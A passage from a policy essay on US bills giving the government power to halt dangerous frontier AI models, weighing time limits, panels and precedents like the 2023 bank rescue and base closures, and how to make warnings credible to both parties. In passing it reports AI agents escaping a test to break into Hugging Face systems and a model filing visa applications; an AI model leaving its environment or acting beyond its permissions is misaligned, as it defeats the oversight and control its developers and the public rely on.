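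The draft of the Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. Its sponsors must have started work before the public knew of the attack, so the bill is weaker evidence that an incident can push the parties to cooperate than it first appeared to be.

The Kill Switch Act allows an order only after an incident has occurred. The government could not use it against a model that was dangerous but had not yet caused an incident, as Claude Mythos Preview was in April. The bill also gives companies 15 days to report an incident, so the official who can issue the order might not learn of the incident for two weeks. The FRONTIER Act would give developers of frontier models 72 hours to report, or 24 if someone's life were in imminent danger.

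Another weakness in the Kill Switch Act is that it excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". OpenAI's agents were in a test when they left for Hugging Face, and so was the Anthropic model that filed visa applications. The government could argue that a test stops being structured when the model leaves it, but it would be better to settle this before an emergency. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, expressly covers development and internal use.

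The FRONTIER Act has the opposite problem, because its threshold for government action is very high. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds of incident that companies must report involve no harm at all, while the government can intervene only against very large dangers. A developer would have to report a small escape, but officials could not order anything without showing a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion of damage.

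The prison term may deter more than the fines. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, nearly seven times the larger fine of $20 million a day. An executive might accept that fine to keep a model running but be unwilling to risk ten years in prison.

The time limits matter most to civil libertarians. An order under the Kill Switch Act has no end date, although the company can go to court at once. Under the FRONTIER Act, the first order expires, but the company may have to wait 45 days before a judge can hear any claim except a constitutional one. The Commerce Secretary can then renew a final order every 90 days without limit, as long as each renewal is based on a new written finding.

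The FRONTIER Act would also take power away from the president. It would be the only legal way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department, which used export law for that purpose in June, could no longer do so, though it might still claim a different purpose, such as ordinary foreign policy. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, similarly objects that a draft Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October would arguably have made blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it already was.

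None of the bills is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to combine a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not introduce a bill before the election. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will die, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

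The bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal is about testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a matching proposal, which would give the Energy Department 90 days to begin evaluating models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The tests would look for dangers including loss of control, "scheming behavior" and threats to infrastructure. The results could help officials justify a shutdown order under another law.

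Newer proposals go further. On 19 November two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", civil penalties, and freedom for states to adopt stronger rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the resulting draft with a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan and the MONITOR Act from Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's would also require approval before any advanced model is released. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary's power to halt models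 would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months.

In early December, the SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, and it had just one. Obernolte had not joined Trahan's revised bill, which no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte's July text did override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, and it set no end date for the override, although Roll Call had described one lasting three years. Senate Democrats will need four Republicans to end a filibuster, and would need 11 to override a veto.

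Sponsors have tried to make a shutdown power attractive to people who want faster progress. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that developers who can stop their agents will release products faster and win more customers. Trump might also see an advantage in a statute, because it would let him halt an American model without claiming that he was controlling exports, and courts would be less likely to overrule him.

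### A bank rescue over a weekend

American bank law already contains an emergency power that several bodies must agree to use. When a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) normally has to choose the solution that costs its insurance fund least, even if customers with more than $250,000 in the bank lose money. A 1991 law allows an exception if that solution would seriously harm the economy. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend the exception, and the Treasury Secretary must approve it after consulting the president.

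Silicon Valley Bank announced heavy losses on Wednesday 8 March 2023. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion the next day. California regulators closed the bank on Friday, when customers were waiting to withdraw another $100 billion. Over the weekend officials looked for a buyer and worried that customers of other banks would panic on Monday. On Sunday the boards of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC voted unanimously for the systemic risk exception, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved it after consulting President Biden. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC then announced that every depositor would have access to their money on Monday morning. They did the same for Signature Bank, which New York regulators had closed that day.

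By law, no more than three of the FDIC's five directors may belong to one party. Its two Republican directors voted with the Democrats. The Treasury had to notify Congress, and Congress's audit office had to review the decision. The FDIC recovered the cost from the banking industry.

Officials can evidently act quickly even when three bodies must agree. But these officials had access to the same figures, had rehearsed for bank failures and had a deadline that nobody disputed. They also had a weekend, when customers could not withdraw money from a closed bank. An AI intrusion would keep spreading over the weekend, and at the earlier example's doubling rate it would grow more than 250-fold between Friday evening and Sunday evening. For AI, it would be safer to let one person act first and require the others to agree afterwards.

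### How Congress closed military bases

For about a decade from the late 1970s, Congress prevented almost every closure of a large military base, because members protected the jobs in their own districts. Most of them accepted that the country had too many bases. In 1988 they agreed on a new procedure before anyone knew which bases would be on the list. Under the version that Congress passed in 1990:

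1. The Defense Secretary published criteria for closing bases, then a list of bases that met them.
2. An independent commission held hearings and could change the list. The president nominated its members after consulting leaders of both parties in Congress.
3. The president accepted or rejected the whole list.
4. The closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against the whole list within 45 days. The president could veto that resolution, so the procedure complied with *Chadha*.

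The United States closed more than 350 military installations in five rounds between 1988 and 2005. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against a resolution to stop that year's closures. Members from affected districts could vote for the resolution and tell voters they had tried to stop the closures, knowing that they would go ahead anyway.

In 1995 President Clinton accepted a list of base closures that included two large Air Force depots, in California and Texas, but announced a plan to keep many of the jobs there by transferring the work to private contractors. Republicans accused him of protecting voters in two big states before the 1996 election. The suspected abuse did lasting damage to the closure process. Congress did not authorise another round until December 2001, and it has authorised none since that round took place in 2005.

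The base closures took months and involved no secret evidence, so they are a poor model for the first hours of an AI emergency but a better one for the weeks afterwards. Congress decided in advance what would happen if it failed to act, and a shutdown law has to do the same.

### A model clause

A short statute could combine these ideas. It would apply when a developer, a cloud company or the director of CAISI certified in writing that a frontier model was running on computers its operator did not control, or that the operator had tried and failed to stop it.

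| Time since the order | Who must agree | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| First 72 hours | The president | No order |
| Next 30 days | Four members of a six-person panel, three from each party's list | The order lapses |
| After that | Congress, by passing a law | The order lapses |

The order would name one model. The developer would have to stop running it and preserve the evidence, and cloud companies would have to cut off any copies. The president could not issue a second order on the same facts, a rule that the FRONTIER Act also applies to its provisional orders. Each chamber would have to vote on an extension by the deadline, with limited debate and a simple majority, so that 41 senators could not end a necessary shutdown by filibuster.

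**A false alarm.** In the earlier example, switching off one model for three days cost $500 million, a price that even the doubter should have accepted, so a 72-hour order would be reasonable. At the same daily rate, the FRONTIER Act's 45 days would cost $7.5 billion, more than even the more trusting hearer should accept without better evidence. (The Commerce Secretary would have to lift the order sooner if the danger passed.)

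Three days may not be long enough to find out what happened. In July, OpenAI took about two days to publish an explanation after its monitoring alarm, and it had full access to its own records. An investigation involving several companies and a foreign government could easily take longer, and the panel would then have to decide with incomplete evidence. Its 30 days would be useful in that case, because the panel could end the order early once the facts were clear.

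The clause as described would fail if a president refused to act, because it permits an order but does not require one. A president who had called the danger a hoax could ignore the certificate.

Congress could reverse the default, as it did for military bases. Once two of the three possible certifiers had reported a loss of control, the statute would automatically require the developer and the cloud companies to halt the model for 72 hours, unless the president cancelled the halt in a signed document that left a record of the refusal. State attorneys general could ask a court to enforce the duty, as the FRONTIER Act would let them do for reporting rules. The certifiers would need to be able to act without the president's permission. It is doubtful that CAISI could, because its director works for the Commerce Secretary. A developer and its cloud company could also both have commercial reasons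 not to report a loss of control.

A clause written in advance can only ensure that the first halt happens without waiting for the president, and cannot make him persuade the public or call a foreign leader.

A president could abuse the power by shutting down a critic's model in the week before an election, using a certificate from an obedient official. If the panel then refused to extend the order, the company would lose three days. That would do real harm, especially if voters relied on the model for news, though a court hearing within 24 hours would reduce it. The president could still do much more harm without the clause. The June ban on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, six times the clause's three-day limit, under a law that required no panel.

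The comparison holds only if the clause replaces the older powers. Otherwise, a president who dislikes the panel's answer can use export law instead on the fourth day. This makes the FRONTIER Act's rule against using other laws one of its most valuable parts. A bill that added a shutdown power without such a rule would mostly give an abusive president another power to misuse.

### The objection from abuse of power

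Civil libertarians doubt that written limits on emergency powers will last. Congress put expiry dates in the PATRIOT Act and then renewed the powers several times, and presidents routinely renew national emergencies. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because a panel that hears only the government's side will usually agree with it. The court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance rejected only 11 of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, although the government sometimes changed or withdrew applications that judges had questioned.

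Supporters of a statute reply that the president already has emergency powers under a collection of older laws and has shown that he will stretch them, so a narrow statute could leave him with less freedom than he has now. This argument is persuasive for a bill that sets short time limits and rules out using the older laws instead. It gives little support to the Kill Switch Act, which would authorise an order of unlimited length and leave the older laws in place.

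Letting the company argue back is a better answer to the secrecy problem. Companies know more about their models than officials do, so they are unusually well placed to expose a weak case. In hearings under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind an order and prove that the evidence was adequate. The model clause could give the panel the same material and require it to publish its reasons, with redactions.

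### Panels that a president can dismiss

The model clause depends on panel members who can say no to the president. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that congressional leaders cannot appoint officials who enforce the law, so the president would have to appoint the members from the two parties' lists. The president might still be able to fire members who refused a request.

In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without giving any of the reasons the law requires. The Supreme Court had upheld that requirement in 1935. It took up the question again in *Trump v. Slaughter* and let Trump keep her out of office while the case continued. At the hearing in December 2025, most justices seemed sympathetic to him. Anyone drafting an emergency law should assume that a president can dismiss members of an independent agency at will. That power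 would also weaken the bank-rescue precedent, because the FDIC's directors might no longer be free to disagree, though the Court has suggested that the Federal Reserve is a special case.

The model clause would still partly work after such dismissals because its orders lapse by default. If a president dismissed the three members from the other party's list, only three would remain, one short of the four votes needed for an extension. If a president refused to appoint anyone, orders would likewise lapse after 72 hours. Congress would have to forbid temporary replacements from outside the lists, or the president could fill the panel with loyalists.

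Dismissing panel members would be more useful to a president who wanted a dangerous model back online, because the shutdown order would expire if the panel could not extend it. Federal judges would be a safer choice in that case because a president cannot dismiss them. Under existing surveillance law, the attorney general can authorise surveillance immediately in an emergency but must apply to a judge within seven days. Three judges could similarly decide whether to extend a shutdown order, with the developer's lawyers present. But judges can decide only cases brought to them, so Congress would have to let the developer, a cloud company or a state apply for an extension when the president would not.

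## Warnings and findings that both parties accept

A statute can let the government halt a dangerous model within hours, but engineers, governors and voters still have to believe the warning behind the order. After the emergency, both parties need to accept the same account of what went wrong, or they will struggle to agree on what to fix. Temporary commissions have sometimes produced such accounts, but far too slowly to help with the warning. A warning's credibility depends on permanent bodies that already have a reputation, and on who delivers it.

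### Why the 9/11 Commission agreed

Congress and President Bush created the 9/11 Commission in November 2002, with five Republicans and five Democrats chosen by party leaders. In July 2004, during a presidential election campaign, all ten members signed its 567-page report without dissent. Congress enacted many of its recommendations that December.

The 9/11 Commission's chairman, Thomas Kean, was a former Republican governor of New Jersey, and its vice chairman, Lee Hamilton, was a former Democratic congressman. They explain their methods in The Christian Science Monitor's *How the D's and R's faded in 9/11 commissioners' task*. They had the members agree on the facts before discussing recommendations. They hired a single staff, organised by subject, whereas most congressional committees have separate Republican and Democratic staffs. Neither would go on television without the other. Members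 ate dinner at one another's homes. No vote split along party lines.

Ernest May, a historian who advised the commission, writes in History News Network's *When Government Writes History* that he and the executive director, Philip Zelikow, planned the report as a narrative. Hamilton saw that a narrative would at least delay a split, because members would start by debating events. They hid the outline from most of the commissioners for months because they feared a partisan quarrel over it. When the White House refused access to the president's daily intelligence briefings, the two sides agreed to let one Republican and one Democrat read the full set.

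Luck also helped the 9/11 Commission produce findings that both parties accepted. The plot developed mostly under President Clinton and succeeded under President Bush, so the commission could match each criticism of one administration with a criticism of the other. Blame for an AI emergency might fall less evenly. If a model escaped while Trump was calling the danger a hoax, Republicans would expect an inquiry to hurt them more than it hurt Democrats.

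### Inquiries that one party did not want

Fear of blame stopped Congress from setting up a commission on the attack of 6 January 2021, when Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. A Democratic and a Republican congressman negotiated the terms, according to BuzzFeed News' *Senate Republicans Killed A Commission To Investigate The Jan. 6 Attacks*, and 35 House Republicans voted for them. WHYY's *Senate Republicans block plan for independent commission on Jan. 6 Capitol Riot* reports that the commission would have had five members from each party, with a Democratic chair and a Republican vice chair who would both have had to approve every subpoena.

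The Senate voted 54 to 35 to take up the bill creating a bipartisan commission on the January 6 Capitol riot, six short of the 60 votes it needed. Jalonick and Mascaro (2021) report in *GOP blocks bipartisan probe of deadly Jan. 6 riot at Capitol* that Republican senators thought Democrats would use the commission against them. A House committee of seven Democrats and two Republicans who had fallen out with their own leaders then investigated the riot, and most Republicans dismissed its findings.

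A proposal for a COVID-19 commission failed while Democrats held the White House and both chambers of Congress. In July 2022 Zelikow told the Niskanen Center (2022) that the bill had cleared a Senate committee with wide support from both parties. Axios (2022) reported that in December congressional negotiators put parts of the bill into a large spending package but left out the commission. An opinion piece, The Hill's *In lieu of a COVID Commission, a new report exposes CDC failures*, says that neither President Biden nor the Democratic Senate leader had shown enthusiasm for the commission, and suggests that Biden may have worried about a credible bipartisan report. Democratic staff wrote the House's 2022 report on the pandemic, according to NACCHO's *House Coronavirus Subcommittee Issues and Discusses Final Report*. Republicans published a very different report after they won the House.

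Zelikow led a private inquiry instead. CIDRAP's *High-level group distills failures, successes of US COVID response* reports that the inquiry concluded that policy failures caused the political conflict, rather than the reverse. Republican and Democratic states had at first made similar choices about what to close. If the inquiry is right, a competent response to an AI emergency would prevent some of the division. Policy failures can't be the whole explanation, because Gadarian and colleagues found Republicans and Democrats behaving differently by 20 March 2020, when the response had barely begun.

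### An AI commission

*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, October 2026) calls for Congress to create a commission that would make its first report within six months. Zoë Baird advised Biden's commerce secretary and now works at the Center for American Progress. The commission would include congressional committee leaders, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts. It would consider what the government must be able to do, what developers and users of AI owe the public, how companies and agencies should share information, and which international agreements, including with China, are most urgent.

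The best evidence on whether this would work comes from Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, which studied all 51 US national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. Commissions achieved more if the government created them after a disaster or scandal, if the executive branch appointed them, and if they had a narrow subject. According to Threat Beat's *Learning from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission*, commissions that the executive created after a crisis had about half of their recommendations carried out on average.

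Baird's commission has poor prospects by Tama's criteria, because it would come from Congress and cover almost the whole of AI policy, and there has been no AI disaster yet. An inquiry limited to the Hugging Face break-in would have better prospects. Trump could appoint it himself, and a president's selfish motives need not ruin the result. Bush created a commission on the faulty intelligence about Iraqi weapons largely to protect his re-election campaign, but Tama credits it with a reorganisation of the FBI that the bureau's director had opposed.

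Tama counts a recommendation as a success if the government adopts it, whether or not it helps. Erik Dahl notes in a review that some specialists think even the 9/11 Commission's reforms accomplished little (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012, *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*).

Congress could also pass a law now that automatically creates a commission after any AI emergency above a certain size. As with shutdown powers, legislators would not yet know which party a commission would hurt, whereas in 2021 and 2022 they did.

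### A permanent investigator

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States without needing a new vote each time. It has five members, at most three from one party. It looks for causes and cannot punish anyone or write rules. Airlines and manufacturers help it gather facts, but their lawyers and insurers cannot take part. The law also bars people from using the board's conclusions in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less to lose by being frank.

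On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter hit an airliner over Washington, killing 67 people. The next day President Trump suggested, without evidence, that diversity hiring was to blame. Six weeks later the National Transportation Safety Board reported 85 dangerously close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport in about three years, and asked for restrictions on helicopter flights. Trump's transportation secretary accepted the restrictions that day. The board had built its credibility over decades, and it had wreckage and flight recorders that no company controlled. Investigators of an AI incident would depend on the developer's logs, so the law would have to require developers to keep them.

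Biden set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, by executive order. The Trump administration dismissed all its members in January 2025 while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American phone companies. The transportation board has more protection because it was created by statute, but that protection is incomplete. Trump removed one of its Democratic members in May 2025.

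Congress could avoid this by putting an AI investigator in its own branch. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, serves for 15 years, and the president cannot dismiss him. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. Such an investigator would therefore be unable to order a shutdown, but could still find out why a model escaped.

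### Testers

CAISI has the expertise to check a developer's warning but very little independence. The White House removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a report that officials had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. His successor left within months. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June ban, but Transformer found that the test results had little influence on the ban.

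That month the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Ted Budd, a Republican senator who opposes slowing AI down, objected in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked the White House to allow publication where possible and praised CAISI for exposing security flaws in Chinese models. By November, officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials said in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics feared that the White House would soften findings to please the industry. Others hoped that being closer to the president would bring more money to CAISI, whose budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

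In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously to write CAISI into law, with $20 million a year (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Writing it into law would make CAISI harder to abolish but would not make it independent. Under a related draft described in Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), the commerce secretary would still choose the director. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish would probably do more than the $20 million to win the other party's trust.

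Private testers are another possibility. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that the state license independent organisations to certify AI models and give certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Transformer describes a federal version in which CAISI would license the organisations. Developers would have to hire one but could ignore its advice. Several competing testers would be harder for one party to capture, and a Republican who doubted one could look to another. But testers paid by developers have a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies were before 2008. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore proposes a separate body to handle accreditation and funding.

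The International AI Safety Report does not depend on any single government. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the more than 100 experts who write it, with advice from people nominated by some 30 governments. It summarises the evidence on AI's dangers without recommending policies. The United States supported the first edition in 2025 but not the second in 2026. A yearly report is too slow to alert officials when a model escapes, but reading it can convince them beforehand that an escape is possible. This raises the prior in the Bayes example, making them more likely to believe a later warning.

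### Who delivers the warning

Experiments on vaccine endorsements give the clearest measure of how much the messenger matters. In 2021, Sophia Pink and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans. Those who saw Republican leaders, including Trump, endorse COVID-19 vaccination reported intentions to get vaccinated that were 7% higher than among those who saw Democratic leaders endorse it, and 5.7% higher than among those who saw neither.

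Bradley Larsen and colleagues spent $100,000 showing YouTube users in randomly chosen counties a 27-second video of Trump recommending the vaccine. Those counties recorded an average of 103 extra vaccinations each, or about 104,000 in total. The estimate is imprecise, and a result that large would occur roughly one time in ten if the video had no effect.

Military officers can also shift opinion, at least on military subjects. Golby, Feaver and Dropp found that opposition from senior officers cut Americans' support for using force abroad by 7 percentage points, while their endorsement raised it by 3 points. In another field experiment, a month of advertisements featuring a retired general, a former Republican congressman and an evangelical scientist raised Republicans' acceptance of climate change by several points in two congressional districts. The experiment compared people in areas with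 and without the advertisements, so it can't show which of the three speakers changed people's minds.

There is less evidence on local officials. Americans have long said in polls that they trust local government more than the federal government, but nobody seems to have compared how people respond to an AI warning from a mayor and one from a president.

These effects are modest and would matter mainly in an emergency that required millions of people to change their behaviour. In such an emergency, two governors, one from each party, should give the warning together, and they should agree to do so before it happens.

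### Reducing the dislike itself

Another approach is to make people less hostile before any warning arrives. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and discussed it briefly with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to speak as a Democrat or a Republican, and to agree or disagree with the participant.

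The fall in affective polarisation described near the beginning occurred when participants talked to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them. It was about 11% compared with talking to an agreeable chatbot from their own party. These participants also saw less distance between their own position and the other party's. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them lowered affective polarisation by about 7%, mostly because participants felt less warmly towards that party. Participants enjoyed the surprising conversations less.

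At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey, and almost every effect had disappeared. In a larger American trial of 25 methods on about 32,000 people, 23 reduced hostility towards the other party, and some of the benefit remained after two weeks. A two-week effect might be enough for a three-day shutdown if someone could reach millions of people with such a method at the right moment. Neither study tested whether less hostile people were more likely to believe a warning.

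### Exercises and private briefings

According to a review in American Scientist, Zelikow's COVID group noted that most members of the White House task force had never worked together under pressure. Joint exercises might fix this, but their effect on cooperation between the parties is largely unmeasured. In January 2017, senior officials from the outgoing Obama administration and the incoming Trump administration rehearsed a pandemic response together. By the time COVID arrived, about two-thirds of the Trump participants had left the government. Civil servants and state emergency managers stay longer, so they may be better to train.

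Private briefings let the president share secret evidence with congressional leaders of both parties, but leaders who believe a warning cannot always persuade their members to act on it. In September 2008 the treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve frightened leaders of both parties into promising quick action on the banks. Eleven days later the House rejected the rescue bill.

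The leaders may also disagree on what to tell the public. In September 2016 intelligence officials briefed the congressional leaders on Russian interference in the election, and the White House asked for a joint public warning. Mitch McConnell, the Republican Senate leader, reportedly doubted the intelligence. The four leaders eventually sent a letter to state election officials that did not mention Russia. Briefing leaders months before an emergency on what evidence would justify a shutdown might work better than briefing them during one.

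### The trouble with balance

When each party has half the seats, their claims can end up getting equal credit even when the evidence favours one side. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied 636 articles on global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural changes could explain it, although most climate scientists held the first view.

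May thought the pursuit of unanimity had also weakened the 9/11 Commission's report, which often set contradictory claims side by side and left readers to guess which was true. He called it "probably too balanced" and thought it was too easy on both presidents. A report on an AI emergency that took a position halfway between an engineer's account and a company's denial would be worse than one that included a dissent.

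Parties can also fight over seats. The Federal Election Commission has six seats, at most three for one party, and needs four votes to act, so it often deadlocks. Expert bodies without party seats are also vulnerable to political interference. In April 2026 the White House dismissed every member of the board that oversees the National Science Foundation, according to Times Higher Education's *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (2026).

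These are good reasons to balance who chooses the experts, but not to balance what the experts conclude. Leaders of both parties could jointly approve each expert, which would keep out loyalists from either side. The parties have agreed on such an appointment before, when the Senate confirmed May by 100 to 0 to a commission seat reserved for a nonpartisan member. The experts should then publish how likely they think a danger is and let those who disagree say why. A party that wants no finding could refuse every name, so the law would need a default, such as letting the existing members stay until both sides agree on successors.

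### Which measures have the best evidence

The list below ranks the measures by how well the evidence supports each as a way to get both parties to accept a warning or finding. The ranking is a judgement, and the measures in the middle are close together.

| Rank | Measure | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A messenger from the listener's own party | Randomised experiments, including one on behaviour | Effects of a few per cent, none measured on AI |
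| 2 | A commission after an emergency | Tama's 51 cases and the 9/11 Commission | Either party can block it |
| 3 | A permanent investigator | Decades of aviation inquiries | No comparison with a country or industry that lacks one |
| 4 | Conversations that challenge expectations | A large randomised experiment | Mostly gone within a month, and measured dislike, not belief |
| 5 | Independent AI testers | CAISI's support in both parties | No test of whether voters believe them |
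| 6 | Joint exercises and briefings | A few cases, with mixed results | Effect on party cooperation unmeasured |

The ranking would change if usefulness also counted. A permanent investigator would do more good than a well-chosen messenger, because it could produce the facts that every messenger needs. Exercises have the weakest evidence behind them, but they cost so little that the government should hold them anyway and measure whether they help.
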